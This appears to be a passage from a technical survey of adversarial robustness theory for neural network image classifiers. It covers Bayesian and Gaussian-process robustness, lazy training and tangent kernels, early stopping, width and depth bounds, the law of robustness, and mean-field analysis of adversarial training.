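They applied the method to Gaussian processes with a ReLU kernel, trained on 100 to 2,000 MNIST images, with test accuracy from 77% to 95%. The main model corresponded to a network with two hidden layers and was trained on 1,000 images. For three test images, they allowed changes only within small patches, of at most 0.05 or 0.15 per pixel. At the larger limit, the bound almost doubled for some patches and barely changed for others.

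The method is restricted to patches because of its running time. Inference takes time proportional to n³, and in the worst case refining the bounds takes time exponential in the number of input coordinates that may vary. The guarantees are exact for the Gaussian process but only approximate for a finite network. They also apply to one input at a time, so they do not show how robustness scales with d.

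Cardelli and colleagues also examined a common defence, which rejects inputs whose predictions have high variance. They computed the ratio of the highest variance near a test image to the variance at the image itself. A higher ratio makes a perturbed image easier to detect. The ratio rose steadily with the number of training images, but it fell quickly and then levelled off as they increased the number of layers from one to ten. In these examples, variance was less useful for detecting perturbed images in deeper networks.

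### Whether gradients cancel in the posterior

A Bayesian prediction averages many functions, whose gradients may point in different directions. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) claimed that these gradients cancel exactly in the limit of infinite width and unlimited data, which would leave an attacker no gradient to follow.

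Their argument assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. A network with zero loss everywhere on this surface has no loss gradient along it, so any remaining gradient must point away from the surface. For every such network, they construct another that agrees with it on the data but has the opposite gradient. If the prior favours neither network, both receive the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

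The existence of an opposite partner does not prove that the whole average vanishes. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, describes the cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier paper and proves it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a linear subspace.

The proof uses the fact that K(x, x_i) in a fully connected network depends only on ‖x‖², x·x_i and ‖x_i‖². Let v be a direction perpendicular to the subspace. Moving x along v leaves x·x_i unchanged, and the derivative of ‖x‖² along v is 2v·x, which is zero. Every kernel value in the formula for m(x) therefore has zero slope along v, and so does the mean. The result holds for any number of training examples.

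The protection in these directions is real and does not merely hide the gradient from the attacker. A step of length ε along v changes ‖x‖² by ε², so it affects the mean only to second order in ε. But Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the variance of the gradient does not vanish, so individual networks drawn from the posterior can still be vulnerable.

But the theorem does not cover perturbations within the subspace. Tens of thousands of colour photographs span the whole input space, so they leave no perpendicular directions. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces if only nearby training points influence a prediction, but they do not prove it. Also assuming zero loss does not help much, because the gradient of the squared loss is zero wherever the loss is zero, even if the output changes steeply nearby.

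Carbone and colleagues tested the claim on finite networks, sampling weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which becomes exact if it runs for long enough. The network for MNIST had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it kept 96% accuracy under a one-step gradient attack and 97% under a 15-step attack. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy to 85%. Carbone and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, but such a result can also mean that the attack was computing its gradients incorrectly.

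Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the published code for both papers and found that this had happened. The code applied the softmax function, which converts outputs into probabilities, twice. It also averaged the gradients of individual networks instead of differentiating the loss of their average prediction. Large outputs then caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. After Feng and colleagues corrected the evaluation, the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had 2.2% accuracy under a 40-step attack.

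They then trained their own Bayesian networks with four inference methods. Under a 40-step attack on MNIST, a convolutional network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 0.6% accuracy, and an ordinary network with the same architecture kept 1.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the figures were 6.7% and 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network kept 4.2% to 5.3% with three approximate Bayesian methods, compared with 4.7% for ordinary training.

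Rejecting uncertain predictions did not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues designed an attack that first changes the prediction and then reduces its uncertainty. They scored detection on a scale where the worst possible detector gets 12.5%, random rejection 50% and a perfect detector 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, all three Bayesian methods scored about 20%, so they tended to reject unaltered images before adversarial ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST had the best score, 60%.

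Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments said to support the theorem about the infinite limit, but not the theorem itself. Bortolussi and colleagues also reported that Bayesian networks resisted attacks that do not use gradients. But those failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful attacks by Feng and colleagues, which are strong evidence that Bayesian averaging does not make networks of this kind robust on these datasets.

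### Lazy training and the initial function

Gradient descent normally produces a single network, so random gradients cannot cancel through averaging over networks. When training on an input x_i, the gradient for each neuron's first-layer weights is a multiple of x_i. Updates therefore never change the components of these weights that are perpendicular to all the training inputs. Unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks these components, they keep their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

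Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved a broader result that does not require data in a subspace. They study a two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_s ReLU(w_s·x)

with inputs of length 1, output weights a_s fixed at random to +1 or −1, and initial first-layer weights with variance 1. They call training lazy if no neuron's weight vector w_s moves further than C_0/√N from its starting point, where C_0 is a constant.

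This small movement is enough for learning. Each of the N neurons can change the output by at most C_0/N, so together they can change it by up to C_0. The untrained output is typically about 0.7, so training can change its sign and the network can learn to classify the data correctly.

However, the gradient with respect to the input barely changes. Its initial length is about √(d/2). Moving the weights changes it directly by at most C_0, and on the order of √N neurons switch on or off, which changes it by order √d/N^(1/4). Both changes are small compared with √d when d and N are large. The ratio of output to gradient therefore remains of order 1/√d, as in the random network, and Wang and colleagues prove that one gradient step of this relative length flips the decision.

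The theorem covers every set of weights within the permitted distance at once, so it applies to any training method, including adversarial training, as long as training stays lazy. For any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, at least 90% of inputs have an adversarial example at a distance of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result also covers rescaled versions of these networks, which make the same decisions.

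The width must be at least of order d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). If the unspecified constants in these bounds equal 1, no width satisfies both until d reaches about three million. As with the earlier theorems on random networks, the evidence at ordinary sizes comes from experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They resized the images to between 25 and 784 pixels and stopped training if any neuron's weights moved too far. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The networks were narrower than the theorem requires for most image sizes, but the shortest one-step perturbation that flipped the decision still shrank as 1/√d relative to the input's norm, where d is the number of pixels. This perturbation grew when they allowed the weights to move further.

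They then used adversarial training while keeping the weights near their initial values. With 1,000 neurons and C_0 = 10, accuracy under attack fell to zero once the perturbation slightly exceeded 5/√d, which is 18% of the input's length at 784 pixels. They also fixed the perturbation at 0.2 and varied the limit on how far the weights could move. Accuracy under attack quickly dropped to zero when this limit was below about 25/√N, but slightly above that value, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack completely.

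At a width of 1,000, this threshold is 0.79 and the initial weight vectors have a length of about 28, so robustness required each neuron to move by less than 3% of its initial length. A plausible explanation is that the trained part of the output had become large compared with the random part. The random gradient has a length of about 20, so withstanding a perturbation of 0.2 requires an output of about 4, roughly six times the typical initial value.

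In Wang and colleagues' proof, the fragility of lazy networks comes from the random function the networks compute before training. The proof does not show that the part learned from data is fragile, and the theorem would not cover a network designed to output zero for every input before training.

### Attacks and features computed from the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments show that the learned part can be fragile as well. Their formula for f_t(x) leaves out the random initial function, and differentiating it gives an attack on the network. For a limit of ε on the change in each pixel, the best single step is

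x − yε · sign(∇f_t(x))

∇f_t(x) = ∇Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))] y

where y in the first line is the label of x. An attacker needs the architecture and the training data but not the weights of the trained network, and can compute the perturbation before training begins.

Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks with small learning rates on MNIST and on cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. The gradients computed from the neural tangent kernel stayed closely aligned with the networks' own gradients throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as attacks that used the networks' weights, and both eventually reduced it to zero. They tested this transfer only in networks close to the lazy regime.

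The kernel also makes it possible to divide a prediction into separate features. Let v_i be an eigenvector of Θ(X, X) with eigenvalue λ_i. At the end of training, the prediction is the sum of n functions:

f^(i)(x) = λ_i⁻¹ Θ(x, X) v_i (v_i·y)

Each of these can act as a classifier by itself. Tsilivis and Kempe call it useful if it classifies new images better than chance, and robust if it keeps some accuracy under attack. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier proposed that networks are fragile because they rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. The kernel gives explicit examples of such features.

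Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. For a picture of a car, one of the first five features appeared to represent the dominant colour and another the horizontal edges. These features were similar across seven architectures. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and many of these looked like noise.

The size of the eigenvalue matters because any function built from a kernel satisfies

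|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_Θ · D(x, x′)

where D is the distance defined by the kernel, as in the guarantee of De Palma and colleagues, and ‖f‖_Θ is the function's norm in the space associated with the kernel. Among functions with the same typical output on the training data, those with smaller eigenvalues have larger norms and so can change more steeply.

The error along v_i shrinks as exp(−ηλ_i t), so a lazy network learns the features with large eigenvalues first. It later learns useful features that are less robust, which raise accuracy on ordinary images but lower it under attack.

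Tsilivis and Kempe tried to make the classifier robust by deleting its non-robust features, but they could not obtain a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. The robust features of the initial kernel were not enough for the task.

### Early stopping and overfitting

If a network learns the less robust features late, stopping training early should improve robustness. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each label is the value of an unknown function f* plus random noise. The adversarial risk is the average, over inputs x, of the largest squared difference between f*(x) and the network's output at any point within distance r of x.

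They assume that f* belongs to a Sobolev space, a class of functions whose derivatives up to order s have finite average squares. For s of at least 1, no method can guarantee an adversarial risk that decreases faster than

r² + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

apart from a constant factor. The r² term remains even with unlimited data, because f* itself can change within the distance r. The other term is the usual error from having only n noisy examples.

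The functions that a ReLU tangent kernel can represent with finite norm form exactly such a space, with s = (d + 1)/2. Hou and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches the optimal rate if it stops at the right time. For d = 5 and a target with this smoothness, that time is of order n^0.55, and the error from limited data then falls as n^(−0.55).

Training until the network fits every noisy label has the opposite effect. If the number of training points within the attacker's reach, which is of order nr^d, grows without limit, the adversarial risk is at least of order

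ln(nr^d)

This bound already holds for training times above n^(1+6/d), or n^2.2 for d = 5. The logarithm arises because the fitted function passes through every noisy label and the attacker can choose the nearby label with the largest error. The largest square among k independent Gaussian errors grows as ln k.

The shape of the tangent kernel makes sharp local errors possible. For one hidden layer without biases, the kernel is proportional to

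‖x‖‖x′‖ [κ_1(c) + cκ_0(c)]

where c is the cosine of the angle between x and x′, κ_1 is the ReLU correlation map, and κ_0(c) = 1 − arccos(c)/π is the share of neurons active at x that are also active at x′. For small angles, κ_1 falls in proportion to the square of the angle, but κ_0 falls in proportion to the angle itself. Each training point therefore contributes a sharp peak. In an experiment with ten training points and 100,000 neurons, Hou and colleagues found that the fully trained function had spikes at the noisy points, while the function from early stopping was smooth.

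A model can have such spikes and still have low average error. Hou and colleagues also analysed a kernel with an added narrow peak. This kernel fits every noisy label, but its average error goes to zero as n grows because the spikes are so narrow that a random test point almost never lands on one. An attacker can find them, and the adversarial risk has the same growing lower bound.

Adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time in the exact kernel predictions for three datasets: a one-dimensional sine curve, a five-dimensional version of it and a medical dataset with ten variables. It grew drastically on the one-dimensional curve and levelled off at a higher value on the other two.

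These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues. Hou and colleagues use paired subnetworks that cancel at initialization, so the initial output is zero and an attack has no random initial function to exploit. They also keep d fixed while n grows, and their constants may depend arbitrarily on d, so their optimal rate does not rule out adversarial distances of order 1/√d.

Their account of overfitting also does not readily explain fragile image classifiers, because it requires many training points within the attacker's reach. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the unit cube are typically about 23 apart, which is nearly the distance from the origin to the cube's centre (about 28). A ball that contained several training points would therefore be far larger than an adversarial perturbation.

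### How the kernel changes during training

The architecture and the distribution of the initial weights determine the tangent kernel before the network sees any data. Lazy training can change how much each feature contributes to the prediction, but it cannot create new features. The robust features of the initial kernel were not enough to build a robust classifier, which suggests that this limitation is serious. In networks trained with ordinary settings, the weights move enough to change the kernel. Recomputing the kernel on a sample of images during training shows this change.

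Tsilivis and Kempe tracked how the kernel matrix rotated as a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, under both standard and adversarial training. They measured rotation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two kernel matrices, which ignores their overall size. In both cases, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training, it moved further from its initial value but settled much earlier.

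Standard training also increased the size of the kernel by orders of magnitude more than adversarial training did. A large kernel value means that a training step on one image strongly affects the output for another, so one might expect a robust network to have smaller values. Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel in its 20 largest eigenvalues, where the robust features of fixed kernels tend to lie, and the directions of the leading eigenvectors changed considerably. The network therefore seems both to rely more on robust features and to learn new ones.

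Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the kernel for longer in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and computed the kernel on 500 images after each epoch. With standard training and three kinds of adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly in the first ten epochs or so. From then until epoch 100, when they first lowered the learning rate, it changed by close to zero from one epoch to the next. Small changes could still add up over those 90 epochs, so the kernel at epoch 100 may have differed from the kernel at epoch 10.

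Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. They show that perturbing the training images shifts the kernel for the original images, and larger perturbations shift it more. Their proof assumes random perturbations that do not depend on the network, so it does not apply to the perturbations an attacker would choose.

When the kernel is nearly constant late in training, a linear model may describe this phase well. Earlier studies found that replacing a network with its linear approximation after a few epochs often gives nearly the same performance as full training, and Tsilivis and Kempe report similar behaviour under adversarial training. But the kernel in this approximation comes from a partly trained network, so it already depends on the data and the perturbations used in training. One cannot calculate it from the initial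 weight distribution alone.

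## What width, depth and initial weight scale do to robustness

Published theorems seem to contradict each other on whether width itself makes networks fragile. Lazy training requires very wide networks, and lazily trained networks have adversarial examples, which might suggest that it does. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derive bounds on a network's sensitivity that grow with its width, and conclude that extra width can reduce robustness. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs a very large number of parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, which suggests that extra width should help.

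Several of these results concern the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f). This is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Lip(f) ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. It equals the gradient's length where the function is steepest. If f(x) is 1, no perturbation shorter than 1/Lip(f) can change the decision at x.

### Upper bounds that grow with width

Huang and colleagues' theorem applies to random networks with Gaussian weights and activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A layer with *a* inputs, *b* outputs and weights of standard deviation *s* stretches a vector by a factor of at most about *s*(√*a* + √*b*). The product of these factors over all layers is an upper bound on the network's expected Lipschitz constant.

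The effect of width on this bound depends largely on how the weights are scaled. If the weight variance is σ_w²/N, each hidden layer contributes a factor of 2σ_w at any width, so the bound remains exponential in depth. Only the first layer's factor, σ_w(1 + √(N/d)), still grows noticeably with N.

Multiplying the factors is also very pessimistic because it assumes that a perturbation leaves each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. For a ReLU network with 20 layers of 1,000 neurons, σ_w² = 2 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 400 million, while the gradient at a typical input has length about 1.4. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum gradient length over all inputs and may well exceed 1.4, but the bound gives little idea of its size.

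Wu and colleagues proved that in lazy training of deep ReLU networks with L layers of N neurons, the gradient of the loss near an input has length at most of order √(NL). Their result applies only to perturbations shorter than a small constant times 1/(L⁶ (ln N)³). For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, that fraction is about 3 billionths, whereas the typical adversarial distance in the linear baseline is 0.018 for an input of length 1 at d = 3,072.

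Both results are upper bounds. An upper bound that grows with width allows the sensitivity to grow, but does not show that it does.

### Average change under random perturbations

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to resolve the contradiction with a different measure. They add a random perturbation δ, drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r, and average the resulting first-order change in the output over perturbations, inputs and initial weights:

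P = E |∇f(x)·δ|

They call P the perturbation stability, although a larger value means a less stable network. With a single output, a random δ has a component of about 0.8r/√d along the gradient, so P/r is about 0.8/√d times the average gradient length. At fixed d, comparing networks by P therefore amounts to comparing their average gradient lengths, which also determine how much a small adversarial perturbation changes the output.

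Their main theorem covers lazily trained ReLU networks without biases, for inputs of length 1. Let s_1, s and s_L be the standard deviations of the initial weights in the first, hidden and last layers, let k be the number of outputs, and let γ = s√(N/2). Up to a constant factor,

P/r ≤ [L^(3/2) N s_1 s_L e^(−N/L³) + √(kN) s_1 s_L] · γ^(L−2)

In mean-field terms, γ² is σ_w²/2, the stretch factor χ1 of a ReLU network. The first term in the brackets bounds how far lazy training can move the gradient from its initial value, and the second comes from the random network.

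Three common initialisations give the following bounds.

| Initialisation | Variances (first, hidden, last layer) | Bound on P/r |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d, 1/N, 1/N | [√(L³N/d) e^(−N/L³) + √(k/d)] · 2^(−(L−2)/2) |
| He | 2/d, 2/N, 2/N | √(L³N/d) e^(−N/L³) + √(k/d) |
| NTK | 2/N, 2/N, 1/k | √(L³N/k) e^(−N/L³) + 1 |

With LeCun initialisation, χ1 = ½, so the bound falls exponentially with depth. Going from 2 to 10 layers reduces the final factor from 1 to 1/16. With He or NTK initialisation, χ1 = 1, and depth affects the bound only through the first term, which grows polynomially with L as long as N is not much larger than L³. At infinite width that term vanishes, so depth has no effect on the bound. If χ1 is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth.

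As width increases, the first term rises until N = L³/2 and then falls, so the bound gets worse, then improves, and finally levels off. At large width it is much tighter than the earlier bounds. For a network with NTK initialisation, 10 layers of 10,000 neurons and one output, the bound is about 1.1 when all constants are set to 1. Zhu and colleagues convert the other two bounds to the same measure. For this network, Wu and colleagues' bound is then about 300 and Huang and colleagues' is about 580,000.

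The rising part of the bound has weaker support than the falling part because the proof relies on an earlier estimate that requires a width of at least order L³d, far above the width at which the bound peaks. Evidence that increasing width reduces robustness in narrow networks therefore has to come from experiments.

Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. At all five depths, P first rose with width and then fell. P increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation. P differed more between depths in convolutional networks with He initialisation. In residual networks, P also increased with depth, but it rose and fell only slightly with width.

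### Small outputs and small gradients

P measures how much the output changes, but a decision changes only when the output crosses zero. LeCun initialisation shrinks both the gradient and the output of a deep ReLU network. In a random network without biases, switching to He initialisation with the same random draws only rescales the output. This multiplies P by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, but leaves every adversarial distance unchanged.

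The exponential benefit of depth cannot last until a deep network has fitted labels of +1 or −1. For a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so with inputs of length 1 the gradient is at least as long as |f(x)|. Once such a network outputs +1 or −1 on its training data, its gradients there have length at least 1 and P/r is at least about 0.8/√d, however deep it is. For a deep enough network, this is larger than the LeCun bound allows. Zhu and colleagues note a related difficulty, that deep networks are hard to train when the signal loses half its energy in every layer.

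They also analysed two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, with initial weights of standard deviation N^(−c), where c is at least 1.5. Early in training, their bound on P falls as the width increases. But when c is 2, the initial output is only of order N^(−3.5), or about 10^(−11) at a width of 1,000, so its gradient must also be tiny. In their experiments, networks with these small initial weights still had much lower P than lazily trained ones after 50 epochs. They did not report P relative to the size of the output, so it is unclear how much harder these networks would be to fool.

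### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke avoid this scaling problem by requiring the model to fit labels of a fixed size. They consider n training examples with labels between −1 and 1 and a model with p parameters. Part of each label is noise that the input cannot predict, with average variance τ² above zero. If the model's mean squared training error is below τ² by a margin ε, then with high probability

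Lip(f) ≥ (ε/τ) √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The parameters must not be extremely large, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate satisfy it, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be close to +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another. At least one of the two shares is at most about exp(−d/Lip(f)²). The probability that this function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/Lip(f)²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

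exp(p − nd/Lip(f)²)

This is tiny unless Lip(f)² is at least of order nd/p.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. With the constants, logarithms and ε/τ set to 1, the law gives the following values for inputs of length 1.

| Parameters | Lower bound on Lip(f) | Largest distance that Lip(f) can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.81 |

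With one parameter per example, the best possible guarantee is 1/√d, the same as the typical adversarial distance of a random linear classifier. Above about 154 million parameters, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls below 1. The bound is then uninformative, because any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on inputs of length 1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

The table shows how the bound scales, not a proven limit for CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimise. For 10 million parameters and Gaussian inputs, that version's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.004, far below the 3.9 in the table.

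The scaling is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke fit all the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant and n(d + 1) parameters by placing a smooth bump of the right height at every training input. Projecting the inputs to fewer dimensions first gives the rest of the trade-off between parameter count and Lipschitz constant. The construction shows that a smooth fit exists given enough parameters, but not that gradient descent will find one. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which models with only the last layer trained stay non-robust at any size, while certain tangent-kernel models reach the bound once the number of parameters p is of order nd.

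The law depends on the noise assumption, because a small model might fit noiseless data smoothly. The law also doesn't apply if training stops when the model's error reaches the noise level, as with the early stopping that Hou and colleagues analysed.

The law constrains only the function's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. A large Lipschitz constant therefore does not imply that typical inputs have adversarial examples nearby.

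### Real datasets and effective dimension

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The images probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. This estimate is much closer to the experimental results than 60,000, or one parameter per training example, although the range for the effective dimension is wide.

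For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels, which implies that a robust network needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they suggested that these networks might be too small. But one of the estimates they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. They caution that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions, so neither estimate is conclusive.

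*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for arbitrary bounded inputs, regardless of the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative. Peter proves the original rate under several weaker assumptions, including one that allows inputs to form a Markov chain instead of being independent.

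### Robust generalisation and distance to the boundary

The law concerns the training data, whereas users care about errors on new inputs under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. If E is the mean squared training error without an attack, perturbations of length r can raise it to at most

(√E + Lip(f)·r)²

On new data, the error under attack is at least τ², because no function can predict the noise. Suppose a random 1% of labels are flipped, so that τ² is about 0.04, and a model with a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 fits every training label exactly. Under perturbations of length 0.02, its training error is at most 0.006, but its error on new data is at least 0.04. A model can therefore be much less robust on new data than on its training data.

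More and colleagues then derive the Lipschitz constant needed to produce such a gap. For all Lipschitz functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For only those with low error under attack, it also depends on the length of the perturbation. This second bound is informative only when ε exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d), plus smaller terms. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and ε cannot exceed 1, so the result is unlikely to apply to images. Neither bound includes the number of parameters.

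von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a law for classifiers that bounds the average distance to the decision boundary directly. This is the adversarial distance averaged over inputs, so rescaling the output does not affect it. As Peter states the result, a classifier that fits n examples has an average distance of at most order

p/(n√d)

where p, at least as large as n, is now the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. When p equals n, the bound is 1/√d, as in the linear baseline. It reaches the length of the input at p = n√d, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10, and says nothing about larger classes. In contrast to the Lipschitz law, this result does limit the robustness of typical inputs, but only for much smaller models.

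### How far the results conflict

The theorems bound different quantities, in different directions.

| Result | Quantity | Bound | Networks or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Lipschitz constant | Upper | Random |
| Wu and colleagues | Steepest loss gradient near an input | Upper | Lazily trained |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average output change under random perturbations | Upper | Lazily trained; two-layer networks early in training |
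| Bubeck and Sellke | Lipschitz constant for labels of fixed size | Lower | Any that fit noisy labels |
| von Berg and colleagues | Average distance to the boundary | Upper | Classifiers that fit the training data |

For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on sensitivity rises with width while the lower bound falls. With all constants set to 1 and 3,072 neurons per layer, the law of robustness requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.9, and the bound of Wu and colleagues allows gradients of up to 96. With 100,000 neurons per layer, the bounds are 0.12 and 548. Sensitivity could therefore rise, fall or stay the same as the network widens without violating either theorem.

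For a single output, the effects of random and worst-case perturbations differ by a factor of about √d at every width, so the choice between them matters much less here than whether sensitivity is measured relative to the output. In random ReLU networks without biases, the ratio of output to gradient has the same distribution at every width, depth and weight variance. In the lazy training theorem by Wang and colleagues, adversarial examples lie at a distance of order 1/√d at every width the theorem covers. Neither result supports the claim that extra width brings adversarial examples closer.

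Measurements that count changed decisions do not depend on the scale of the output. Wu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class an attack fails to change, so a higher value is better. They trained 34-layer residual networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which λ sets the penalty for predictions that change under attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

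| Relative width | Accuracy without attack, λ = 6 | Stable predictions, λ = 6 | Accuracy under attack, λ = 6 | Accuracy under attack, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 48.0% (λ = 9) |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% (λ = 12) |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% (λ = 18) |

At the same λ, wider networks changed their predictions slightly more often, but they also classified more images correctly to begin with. Once λ was large enough, the widest network had the highest accuracy under attack. Greater width can therefore make predictions less stable and still improve accuracy under attack, which is the result that matters to a user.

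Where the extra parameters go also matters. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained three-stage residual networks on CIFAR-10. A network with a narrow last stage and 17 million parameters had 55.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.1% for a uniformly wide one with 66 million. Narrowing the first stage lowered the measured sensitivity of that stage but not of the whole network, although the product bound would fall in both cases.

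## Adversarial training analysed with mean-field theory

Adversarial training searches for the worst permitted perturbation of each training input and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed input. The mean-field recursions cannot describe this directly. They average over random weights with the inputs held fixed, but adversarial training chooses each perturbation using the current weights, so the perturbed input depends on them. The recursions also go from one layer to the next, while the worst perturbation depends on the whole network.

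*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) addresses both problems by treating the network as a single random matrix. The theory covers deep plain and residual networks and requires no assumptions about the data. Exact theories of adversarial training exist only for much simpler models.

### The input Jacobian as a Gaussian matrix

The networks in this theory have L trainable layers of N neurons between two fixed random matrices. The first matrix maps the d input values to N neurons, and the second maps N neurons to k outputs. A ReLU network is linear around almost every input, so one can write it exactly as

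f(x) = J(x)x + a(x)

where J(x), the input Jacobian, has k rows and d columns, and a(x) collects the effects of the biases.

Kumano and colleagues proved that, for any fixed input and large N, the entries of J(x) are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance ω^L/d. Here ω is σ_w²/2 (the stretch factor χ1) in a plain ReLU network and 1 + σ_w²/2 in a residual network. The offset a(x) is also Gaussian and independent of J(x). The Jacobian varies with the input, but its distribution is the same at every input. In a test with 10,000 random networks, each with ten layers of 5,000 neurons, the histogram of one entry of J(x) matched the prediction. The histogram did not match at a width of 10, but the agreement improved as the width increased.

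The next step is to bound how far an attacker can move the output. The adversarial loss in this theory is

A(x) = max ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖_q over all η with ‖η‖_p ≤ ε

and the bound is

A(x) ≤ εβω^(L/2)

The constant β depends on the norms that measure the perturbation and the output change. Kumano and colleagues derived it for six combinations.

| Norm of the perturbation | β for output change in ℓ1 | β for output change in ℓ2 | β for output change in ℓ∞ |
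|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | k√(2/(πd)) | √(k/d) | √(2 ln k/d) |
| ℓ2 | – | 1 + √(k/d) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | – | – | √(2d/π) |

The last entry corresponds to an attacker who changes every pixel by ε, choosing each sign so that all the changes push one chosen output the same way. The total effect is ε times the sum of d absolute values, each averaging about √(2ω^L/(πd)). For MNIST, where d is 784, β is 22.3. With ω = 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 can move an output by about 2.2.

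This bound is exponentially tighter than that of Huang and colleagues, which multiplies together the greatest stretching of each layer. But the proof is weak at one step, because the bound depends on the greatest stretching at any input, while the theorem describes J(x) only at an input chosen without knowledge of the weights. Bubeck and colleagues needed a covering argument to control the gradient at all nearby points in their proof about one-step attacks. The problem disappears when ε is small enough that the Jacobian stays constant, and the bound then becomes an equality for most norm combinations.

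In experiments on random networks with three layers of 40,000 neurons and 100 outputs, the attacks came close to the bound for all six combinations. A few slightly exceeded it, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to finite width. When both norms are ℓ2, the bound requires a width above about 10,000, and attacks exceeded it more as depth increased to 100 layers. This fits Pennington and colleagues' calculation for networks whose hidden layers are only as wide as the input and output. At the edge of chaos, the largest singular value of such a network grows as √L, whereas that of a square matrix of independent Gaussian entries with the same variance would be about 2 at any depth.

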